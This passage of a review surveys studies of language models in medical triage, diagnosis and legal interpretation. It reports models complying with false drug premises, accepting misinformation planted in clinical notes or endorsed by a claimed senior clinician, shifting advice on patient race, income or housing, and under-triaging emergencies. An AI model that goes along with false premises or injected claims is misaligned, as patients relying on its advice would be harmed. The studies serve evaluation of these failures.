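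The models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in an earlier test, so they had the information needed to spot the mistake. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied with all 50 requests, and Llama-3-8B complied with 47. Llama-3-70B refused most often, turning down 21 of the 50 requests.

When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse and should first recall how the two drugs were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained why. Llama-3-8B also refused far more often than before, but usually without identifying the mistake. Missing knowledge alone therefore does not explain the original failures.

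The request could sometimes make sense, because brand-name and generic products can contain different inactive ingredients, and a company can recall one product while others stay on sale. Even then, a good answer would have explained that the active drug was the same.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024. Some evidence suggests that the problem continued in later models. Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

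### False claims in notes and social media posts

In the Chen experiment, the mistake came from the user. Omar and colleagues instead studied false claims in documents that a model has to read, in a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes more than 3.4 million runs across 20 models. Two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. The researchers also used 140 examples of health misinformation from social media and some invented vignettes. They asked the models to identify any false medical information.

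The models accepted the false claims about 32% of the time overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The rate was almost 47% for hospital notes and 9% for Reddit posts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted the advice in one altered note that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk.

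The gap does not show the effect of the source alone, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* wrongly describes the experiment as presenting the exact same claim in casual and in clinical language. Popular myths may be easier to recognise because the models' training data probably included articles debunking them. A false sentence may also be harder to spot in a long and otherwise accurate note. Researchers would have to put the same claim in both kinds of text to separate these explanations.

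Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, and the rate for other models reached 63.6%. One model's rate was close to zero only because it did not answer in the required format.

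The researchers also kept the text the same and changed how the user asked about it, which allows a cleaner comparison. Models accepted a claim less often, in roughly one in eight cases, when the user added that many people believed it, and more often when the user added that a senior clinician endorsed it. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt assertively stated someone else's incorrect opinion.

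A senior clinician's endorsement is normally some evidence that advice is sound, so a model is not wrong just to give it weight. But a model usually cannot verify who is typing, and in this experiment the endorsed advice was false.

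## Tests that change a patient's race, sex, income or housing

The stigmatizing notes in the last section criticized the patient. Several teams have tested whether neutral facts, such as that a patient is homeless or has a high income, also change a model's advice. Some found large differences, others found none, and two very similar studies found opposite effects for the same groups.

### Emergency patients with 31 identities

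Omar and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half the cases came from real patients and half were synthetic. One version of each case was a control, and the other 31 gave the patient an identity such as "unhoused", "high-income" or "transgender".

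All nine models changed some recommendations when the patient's identity changed. TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* reports that they recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, so these groups risked unnecessary treatment as well as neglect.

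Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment in 74% of cases when the patient was unhoused, 77% when the patient was White and unhoused, and 80% when the patient was Black and unhoused. The fair comparison for race is between the last two, a gap of 3 percentage points. The effect of homelessness itself can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the rate for the control.

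For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. The LGBTQIA+ label may account for only part of this excess, because a model that recommends too many assessments for everyone would also have a high ratio.

### Stomach complaints and dizziness

Two smaller studies with some of the same researchers each looked at one specialty. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used 100 computer-written cases of patients with digestive complaints, which two senior specialists reviewed. Ten models answered four questions about a control version and 33 labelled versions of each case.

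The clearest differences again concerned mental health. The odds of a model recommending a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for control patients, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If models referred 20% of control patients, for example, they would refer about 29% of patients labelled Black and unhoused.

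Each model answered each version of a question only once, so the study has no measure of how much the answers would vary between identical runs. Random variation would mostly cancel out over the 1,000 answers behind each label, but the effect of adding any label, regardless of group, would not. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, the label "White" changed one small Qwen model's triage level in 4.8% of cases, and "Non-Hispanic Black" changed it in 4.3%. A researcher who tested only the second label could have mistaken its effect for bias against Black patients.

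Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, used nearly the same design with 12 models and repeated every prompt ten times, but their models recommended mental health referrals less often for the same kinds of patients than for the control. The rate was 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women, 9.1 points lower for Black homeless patients and 7.7 points lower for homeless patients whose race was not given. The models recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients, whereas low-income patients in the *Nature Medicine* study often got fewer tests.

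The studies used different sets of models and different complaints, and either difference could have reversed the effects. A hospital could not correct for this bias with one general rule, because it would need to know the bias's direction for each model and complaint.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, using two values for each, which made 32 versions of every case. Each model answered each version 25 times. The models listed the ten most likely diagnoses, and the researchers recorded where the experts' first choice appeared on the list.

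Changing at least one characteristic significantly changed the average rank of that diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases (58%) for Qwen and Baichuan, and in 5 cases (26%) for Ernie. These percentages count cases with a significant shift in average rank, so they are not flip rates. For each characteristic, the researchers could compare 400 answers from a model with another 400, enough to detect small shifts in the average. Among all the diagnoses the experts had listed, the significant shifts averaged between 0.29 and 0.45 places, depending on the characteristic.

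The shifts did not consistently favour one group. In one emergency case, the models ranked acid reflux, the correct first choice, lower for men than for women (average rank 4.01 against 3.18), but they ranked a blood clot in the lung higher for men. A few differences were much larger. Qwen put panic attack, the experts' first choice in another case, among its top three diagnoses in 98.3% of answers for patients with little education and in 30.8% for patients with a university education.

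Insurance had a more consistent effect. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another facility 4.5 percentage points more often, a difference that came mainly from Qwen and was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Liu and colleagues interpret these transfers as a possible refusal to treat people who may not be able to pay. They found no significant differences in advanced imaging.

### Race and sex in emergency triage

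In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of a set of real emergency patients' records, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They asked seven models to assign the resulting 2,280 versions a level on the Emergency Severity Index, where a lower number is more urgent.

Five of the seven models gave significantly different levels by race, and three of those also did so by sex. The largest gaps were well over half a level. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. The other two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini (the only reasoning model), showed no significant differences.

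In Lee and colleagues' averages, White men were the lowest priority in three of the seven models, in one of them tied with Asian men, and Gemini ranked them second highest of the 12 groups. These results do not support the researchers' claim that White men were consistently the lowest priority across all models. A safer conclusion is that several models had strong but different preferences, which did not follow the usual pattern of worse care for minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have caused this, but they did not test the idea.

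They also conclude that asking a model to think step by step consistently reduced bias. This removed all the significant differences for Claude 3 Sonnet, but GPT-4o still gave different levels by race, and its differences between combinations of race and sex became significant.

### Studies that found no difference

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) compared GPT-4 with three physicians on 45 vignettes. UCLA Health's *Conversational artificial intelligence/large language model can accurately diagnose and triage health conditions* reports that GPT-4 diagnosed and triaged about as well as the physicians, and that its performance did not vary by the patient's race or ethnicity.

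The result is evidence only against large effects. Even if no answer had changed in 45 cases, the true rate of changed answers could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The team also warns that the vignettes may have been in GPT-4's training data, in which case it could have reproduced the answers whatever the patient's race.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Human clinicians undertreat pain in racial and ethnic minorities, so a model trained on their writing could do the same. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some in several settings, on six pain cases of their own. They tested most of the models on another 50 cases written by a clinician. They varied the patient's race and sex, using every combination of four races and two sexes, and compared each version with the one for a White man. Some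 prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them, mainly through a name.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Six differences were significant when the correction covered only the tests within a single model and outcome, and all six favoured Black patients. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the data ruled out differences in pain rating of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. In the median across models and settings, changing the patient's identity altered answers about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

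The results for opioids were less precise. For 9 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. Many models offered an opioid in nearly every case, so there were few close decisions that a label could change.

The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. The same Gemma model recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when it ran on a different service at higher numerical precision.

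The study shows how easily such a test can go wrong. In a pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of answers, so those answers could not reveal bias. Later, Gemma seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but nearly all of the gap came from Greg Baker, one of the two White male names. If the researchers had used only that name for White men, they would have reported a racial difference.

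The test of ChatGPT Health described in the next section also found no significant effect of race or gender. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*. They found that 22 reported bias, but they warn that journals publish negative results less often. Null results may therefore be more common than the published studies suggest. Several of the 24 studies concerned tasks such as writing recommendation letters rather than treating patients.

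### Why the results differ

The null results all concern race, ethnicity or sex, while many of the largest effects in the other studies involve housing, income or gender identity. Young and Matthews cite a triage study by Jarrett and colleagues that tested both kinds of label. Homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. The kind of label cannot fully explain why the studies' results differ, because Lee and colleagues found clear effects of race.

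The type of decision probably also matters. Whether to suggest a mental health assessment for someone with stomach pain is a loose judgment that a small influence can change. The facts of a case constrain a pain rating more tightly. In Young and Matthews' 50 cases, differences between the cases explained at least 79% of the variation in each model's ratings. Tessler and colleagues found that the gaps in their dizziness study shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, which also suggests that labels have the most influence when the clinical facts don't settle the decision. The UCLA study measured performance, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

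There is some evidence that newer models are less biased. An earlier team found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same pain cases that Young and Matthews used. But the 2026 dizziness study found gaps of up to 12 points, and all nine recent models in the last section responded to stigmatizing notes. Newer models may have lost the crudest racial bias in short, clear cases while remaining sensitive to other cues.

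Young and Matthews found no significant differences when names implied race and sex. The few significant differences within a model appeared only with stated labels, such as "Black woman". This makes it less likely that explicit labels masked bias by prompting models to answer more carefully.

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. The UCLA study could easily have missed a modest effect, while Liu and colleagues could detect shifts too small to matter to a patient. But neither problem explains why one study found a gap of 12 points while another measured the effect well and found none.

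### Instructions to consider diversity

Models can also add demographic details to an answer when the case contains none. A model's operator, such as a hospital or company, can add standing instructions to every prompt, and some guidance recommends telling clinical models to keep equity in mind. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, tested a one-sentence instruction of this kind. They gave 47 models medical multiple-choice questions with no added instruction, an irrelevant instruction, a neutral clinical instruction, or an instruction about diversity.

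With the diversity sentence, 33.1% of answers mentioned demographic details that were not in the question, up from 0.7% without it. The share rose in every model. The irrelevant instruction left the share at 0.7%, so the increase came from the sentence's content rather than the added length. Different phrasings produced rates from 14% to 56%.

In 91% of these answers, the added detail was a general statement about a population, such as how common a disease is in some group. The models invented a characteristic for the patient in 0.71% of all answers given with the diversity sentence. Mardian and Liu describe the additions as rewriting who the patient is, but that is true of only a small part of them.

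In 2.4% of answers, the added material changed the model's choice, almost always to a wrong option. For example, under the other three test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a 40-year-old woman with silent thyroiditis, a painless inflammation of the thyroid. With the diversity sentence, it discussed rates among Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

Overall accuracy fell by less than 2.4 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. Either the sentence also corrected some wrong answers, or the model that judged the answers labeled some mistakes as caused by demographics when they would have happened anyway. The harm is small on average, but an operator who adds such a sentence to prevent bias should check how it changes the answers.

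### What a label implies

An objection from research outside medicine applies to all the tests that change a patient's label. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) compared models standing in for shoppers in pricing experiments with a real experiment on 40 products. They argue that when a prompt changes one fact and leaves others unstated, the model may respond as if the unstated facts had changed too. If a prompt raises the price of a coffee, for instance, the model might respond as if the café were also more upmarket. The experiment then no longer isolates the effect of price.

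The same could happen with patients. A model given the word "unhoused" may infer that the person has missed earlier treatment, uses drugs or has nowhere to recover. Both versions list the same symptoms, but the model may in effect be assessing two different cases. The dizziness results fit this explanation, since a more detailed case leaves less to infer.

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model how the experiment works. This would probably defeat the purpose of a bias test, because a model told that researchers are varying race could avoid giving different answers. Researchers could instead state more facts about the patient, but Gui and Toubia warn that this can give those facts artificial importance.

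The reply to the objection is that clinicians read the same labels in medical records, which often mention housing and insurance. A model used in a hospital would process those records, and its advice would reflect the same assumptions as in the test. The patient receives that advice whatever the reason for it. The tests therefore measure a real effect of the label, but they do not identify which assumption caused it, and whether the change was a mistake can depend on that assumption.

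Some differences are clinically justified. Lee and colleagues accept that a patient's sex may sometimes justify a different triage level, although the Emergency Severity Index has no explicit rules for sex or race. A doctor might also admit a patient with pneumonia because the patient has no home to recover in. But a high income is not a medical reason for an MRI scan.

Mental health referrals are harder to judge. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a doctor could defend offering all of them an assessment. But that reason applies whatever the patient's complaint, so it doesn't explain why models refer homeless patients more often for stomach trouble and less often for dizziness.

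## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its replication

In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Of the four details they varied, only remarks by family and friends had a significant effect. When a second team later gave the same vignettes to other models in four formats, the models under-triaged between 17% and 50% of emergencies, depending on the format.

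### How the test worked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and the researchers tested it through the ordinary website from 9 to 11 January. It ran on gpt-5-mini, a small reasoning model. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

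Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender, whether the prompt included a remark, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care. The obstacles were problems with insurance, transport or work. The tool answered each of the 960 prompts once, in a new conversation.

The researchers told the tool to use only the information in the message and to give a short explanation, one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department), and a confidence percentage. The tool had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked questions. The researchers did not try any other prompt wording.

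### Where the 52% comes from

Only four of the 60 vignettes had emergency care as the single correct answer. They covered two conditions, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each vignette had 16 versions, so the tool gave 64 answers. It under-triaged the patient in 33 of them (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

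At a reviewer's prompting, the researchers also tested four classic emergencies, and the tool sent every patient to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues give these numbers of under-triaged answers:

| Condition | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

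Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The tool often identified the warning signs but treated other signs, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, as reassuring. It seems to have treated normal potassium and kidney results the same way in the ketoacidosis case.

The 16 versions of each emergency vignette are not independent cases. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer made this point about all 960 responses, and the researchers agreed. Adding the classic cases would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, but this would not be a better estimate of real-world performance, because the rate depends on which emergencies the researchers choose. They chose these four because they were textbook cases. They also tested these cases on 27 January, when OpenAI may already have updated the model.

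Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* wrongly reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of all cases. Among clear cases of every urgency level, 43 of its 480 responses (9%) under-triaged the case. Over-triage was more common, at 25%. It told many patients to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

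### Remarks by family and friends

The researchers tested each of the four added features in two ways. In clear cases where the right answer was C or D, they counted under-triage. In edge cases, where two adjacent levels were acceptable, they counted any shift from the tool's baseline answer for that vignette.

| Change to the vignette | Under-triaged clear cases, before and after (of 112 each) | Shifts in edge cases, before and after (of 240 each) |
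|---|---|---|
| Remark added | 20 and 15 | 8 and 32 |
| Obstacle to care added | 19 and 16 | 17 and 23 |
| Black instead of white | 16 and 19 | 23 and 17 |
| Woman instead of man | 16 and 19 | 18 and 22 |

Only the effect of the remark in edge cases was statistically significant. The estimated effect of race is imprecise, since the data are compatible with an under-triage rate from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients.

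The researchers report the effect of the remark as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. This does not mean that a shift became twelve times as likely. The rate rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, which is a fourfold increase. Odds divide the number of shifts by the number of answers that did not shift, so the crude odds ratio is

$$\frac{32/208}{8/232}\approx 4.5$$

The published figure is larger because it comes from a regression that estimates the effect within each vignette. Some vignettes shift easily and others hardly ever do, and pooling them makes the odds ratio smaller. For example, if a remark raises the chance of a shift from 1% to 10% in one vignette and from 50% to 92% in another, the odds rise about elevenfold in each. But the average chance rises only from 25.5% to 51%, an odds ratio of about 3. The regression is a legitimate analysis, but the two rates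 show more clearly how often advice changed. The interval is wide because the edge cases produced only 40 shifts.

The article's abstract describes the remarks as minimizing the symptoms, as in "My friend said it's nothing serious", but according to the methods, some were false alarms. This may be why the 40 shifts went both ways, 21 toward less urgent care and 19 toward more. In 30 of the 32 shifts that occurred with a remark, the advice stayed within the urgency levels that the physicians had accepted.

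The study ran each prompt only once, so it has no baseline for how often the tool's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. The obstacle sentences are a rough substitute because, like the remarks, they add text without adding symptoms. They raised the number of shifts only from 17 to 23, so the longer prompt alone probably does not explain the effect of the remarks.

The researchers suggest that remarks had no effect in clear cases because strong clinical signals outweigh them. Their data are a weak test of this. The researchers measured under-triage in clear cases, so a shift toward more urgent care counted only if it corrected an error. Of the 35 under-triaged answers, 33 came from the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, and the tool already under-triaged asthma most of the time without a remark.

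Remarks did affect a different model's recommendations in these clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a remark but in only one of the eight with a remark. For asthma, it recommended emergency care in five of the eight versions without a remark and two of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every version of both vignettes.

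### The suicide crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For one man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the vignette that gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal test results. The added results were irrelevant, because normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often when the vignette included test results.

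The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. One scenario in each group produced all or nearly all of these banners. These totals give little support to senior author Girish Nadkarni's description of the banners as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The banner was clearly unreliable, but seven scenarios are too few to show that it favoured lower-risk patients.

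### One letter or free text

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that the answer format had caused some of the missed emergencies. They first wrote 17 scenarios of their own with the help of language models, including an asthma attack that required emergency care. They gave the asthma scenario to five models 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text, keeping the medical content the same. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

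| Model | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the models, the effect of format was about as large as it could be. The two Claude models did not change with the format, but Claude Opus was sensitive to wording in another test of the same case. When it had to answer with a letter, it chose emergency care in all five runs of a very short patient message and in none of five runs of a longer, more realistic one.

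The effect also depended on the case. When GPT-5.2 had to answer with a letter, it usually under-triaged this asthma patient but chose emergency care in all 16 versions of the original symptoms-only asthma vignette.

Across the 17 scenarios, the models were right 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text and 63.6% of the time when they had to follow the original test's rules. An earlier version of the paper reported only this study and argued that natural conversation "rescues" triage. The team dropped that general claim after a second study found the opposite.

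### The original vignettes in four formats

In the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the baseline version of the 60 original vignettes, in which the patient was a white man and there was no remark or obstacle to care. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette in the way a patient might write it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Six models then answered both wordings, once with a letter and once in free text.

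| Wording and answer format | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, free text made the results worse. With the original wording, the change in overall accuracy was small and not statistically significant. With patient wording, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower when models answered in free text than when they answered with a letter. The accuracy of Claude Opus, which the format had not affected in the asthma test, fell from 85.8% in the original format to 76.7% with patient wording and free text.

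The reported significance tests treat related vignettes as independent, so they overstate the certainty of the smaller differences. The emergency rates again come from only two conditions.

The second team could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, but the original study's data allow a comparison. On the same 60 baseline prompts, ChatGPT Health was right 80.0% of the time, close to the 81.8% for the six models. It under-triaged one of the four emergencies. That count is partly luck, because ChatGPT Health got the symptoms-only asthma case right in only one of 16 versions, which happened to be the baseline.

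### Turning prose into a letter

Researchers can record a letter answer directly, but they have to convert free text to a level first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, read each free-text answer and assign it a level from A to D. They told the models to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the patient got worse.

The scale has no level for same-day care between C (within 24 to 48 hours) and D (now). In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the free-text answers typically advised the patient to check blood sugar and ketones at once, seek care the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The judges often scored this advice as C, which counted as under-triage. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

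The two judges also disagreed with each other. With the original wording, one judge classed one of the model's six free-text answers to this case as emergency advice, and the other classed five of the same six that way. This gap comes entirely from the scoring.

Scoring may not explain the whole difference between formats. The letter and the free text came from separate runs, and a model may give different advice when it can explain its answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate these two causes. They could have separated them better by asking each model to choose a letter after writing its free-text answer.

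*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect inside three smaller, openly available models, using the same 60 vignettes. With patient wording, free text raised the accuracy of the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, by 17 points and lowered that of Gemma 3 12B by 10. In both formats, a simple classifier could identify emergencies from a model's internal activity on the case description. This signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. The format therefore seems to mainly affect the choice of answer, although the models may not use the signal that the classifier detects.

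Clinicians also disagreed about the right answers. A physician on the replication team reviewed a small sample, weighted toward difficult cases, and rated 20 of 23 free-text answers as safe. Two of those 20 advised care within 24 to 48 hours in the disputed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider even mild ketoacidosis an emergency by definition, and their three physicians had agreed closely on the triage levels. Both teams relied on their own co-authors for these judgments, so a separate panel would be needed to resolve the disagreement.

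### Replies from OpenAI and the researchers

OpenAI told Pulse that it welcomed independent research and continually updates the tool, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use it. According to Gizmodo, a spokesperson said the study tested immediate decisions, whereas follow-up questions in real conversations can change the risk assessment.

The replication gives this objection some support. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question, which the original prompt had ruled out. But neither study let the patient answer, so neither shows whether a conversation would have corrected the mistakes. Patients may also leave out important symptoms or misread the advice, as trials with real users, described in a later section, have found.

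Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication, but they answered similar objections during peer review. A reviewer suggested letting the tool respond freely and sorting the answers afterwards. They kept the fixed format because it made the results reproducible and reduced subjective interpretation, but listed it as a limitation. Their concern about interpretation was reasonable, since the judges disagreed with one another.

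They also argued that real patients give less complete information, so errors in practice would probably be at least as common. This is plausible for a single message, but less so for a conversation in which the tool can ask for missing details.

Nadkarni has since described the results more narrowly. In Riddle (2026), *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, he says that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but had trouble with more complicated cases where timing mattered.

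### What survives

The 52% figure is accurate for one product on two conditions in January 2026, but a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Other tests have produced much lower rates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 415 chatbot responses to psychiatric emergencies (5.5%) were under-triaged. The paper also reports that OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. On respiratory questions, Xiao and colleagues found that 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5 were under-triaged.

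*OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's free default model and performs about as well as OpenAI's strongest models on the company's own health tests. These tests do not show whether the model still makes the asthma error.

That error is the best-supported part of the emergency finding. In the replication, the six models usually recommended less than emergency care for the symptoms-only asthma patient in all four formats. They chose emergency care in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and no more often with any other format. The answer format therefore cannot explain this result. However, the physician on the replication team doubted that the patient needed the emergency department.

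The finding that remarks affect advice in borderline cases also stands, since the replication did not test it on ChatGPT Health. The effect was real but modest and rarely moved advice outside the acceptable range. The Claude Opus results suggest that remarks can do more harm in other models, but they come from two vignettes with one run per version.

It is well established that answer format affects models' decisions, but the direction of the effect depends on the model, the case and the wording, and the effect is not always large. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, chatbots recognised 94.4% of psychiatric emergencies when they chose a letter and 96.2% when they wrote a one-sentence recommendation. For the written recommendation, they were told to state the timing of any medical assessment, which probably made their answers easier to place on the triage scale.

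Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that each model can ask its questions before researchers score its advice. This test would best address OpenAI's objection, but no one has run it yet.

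## Tests that reword questions of legal meaning

Many lawsuits depend on whether something falls under a word in a contract or statute. When the text doesn't settle this, American judges often look for the word's ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers of English would take it to mean. In the most extensive test so far of language models on such questions, 15 models gave contradictory answers to almost every dispute when researchers reworded the question, even though developers train models on far more English than any judge could read. Most of those models were small, and some evidence suggests that newer ones are more consistent.

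### Why a judge consulted chatbots

James Snell, a landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard. A girl fell from it and was injured, the owner sued Snell, and his insurer refused to defend him. Judge Branch explains in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) that the trial court sided with the insurer because the accident did not arise from "landscaping" as the policy used the word. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit also ruled for the insurer. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance magazine, the appeals court largely avoided interpreting the word because state law made Snell's insurance application part of the policy.

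Another judge on the panel, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. In his separate opinion, reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), he proposed only that judges "consider" whether models "might" help. He reasoned that a model can predict how ordinary people use words because its training data range from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads.

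Newsom consulted language models again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the defendant had pointed a gun at a convenience store cashier. Judge Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court that it was bound by its earlier decisions. Newsom agreed, but The Lawyer Mag's *US 11th Circuit judge explores AI's role in interpreting multi-word legal terms* reports that he doubted whether the phrase fits a robbery without physical contact. Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) explains that he turned to models partly because no reputable dictionary defines the whole phrase.

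Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained." AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* reports that he found a "common core" in the answers and compared the small differences between them to those in a survey of the public. Repeating one question measures only run-to-run instability. He also asked for a definition, so he still had to decide whether that definition covered a cashier held at gunpoint.

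### One insurance claim in nine phrasings

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested the effect of rewording the question itself. They used 138 short insurance disputes from a 2023 survey led by Brandon Waldon, who also worked on the new study. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages the GPS device in his car, and he files a claim.

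The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways. Every prompt told the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed word, in this case "accessory". The table shows the questions, slightly shortened, and the answers that logic requires.

| Question | Answer if the claim is covered | Answer if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes | No |
| Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes | No |
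| Is Steve not covered, yes or no? | No | Yes |
| Do you agree that Steve is covered? | Yes | No |
| Do you agree that Steve is not covered? | No | Yes |
| Do you disagree that Steve is covered? | No | Yes |
| Do you disagree that Steve is not covered? | Yes | No |
| A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A | B |
| A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B | A |

A consistent model's answers all come from the same column. If a model answers "yes" to both the first and the third question, it has treated the claim as both covered and not covered. A model that ignored the case, always answered "yes" and always picked the same letter would split five to four on every dispute, which is the least consistent result possible with nine questions.

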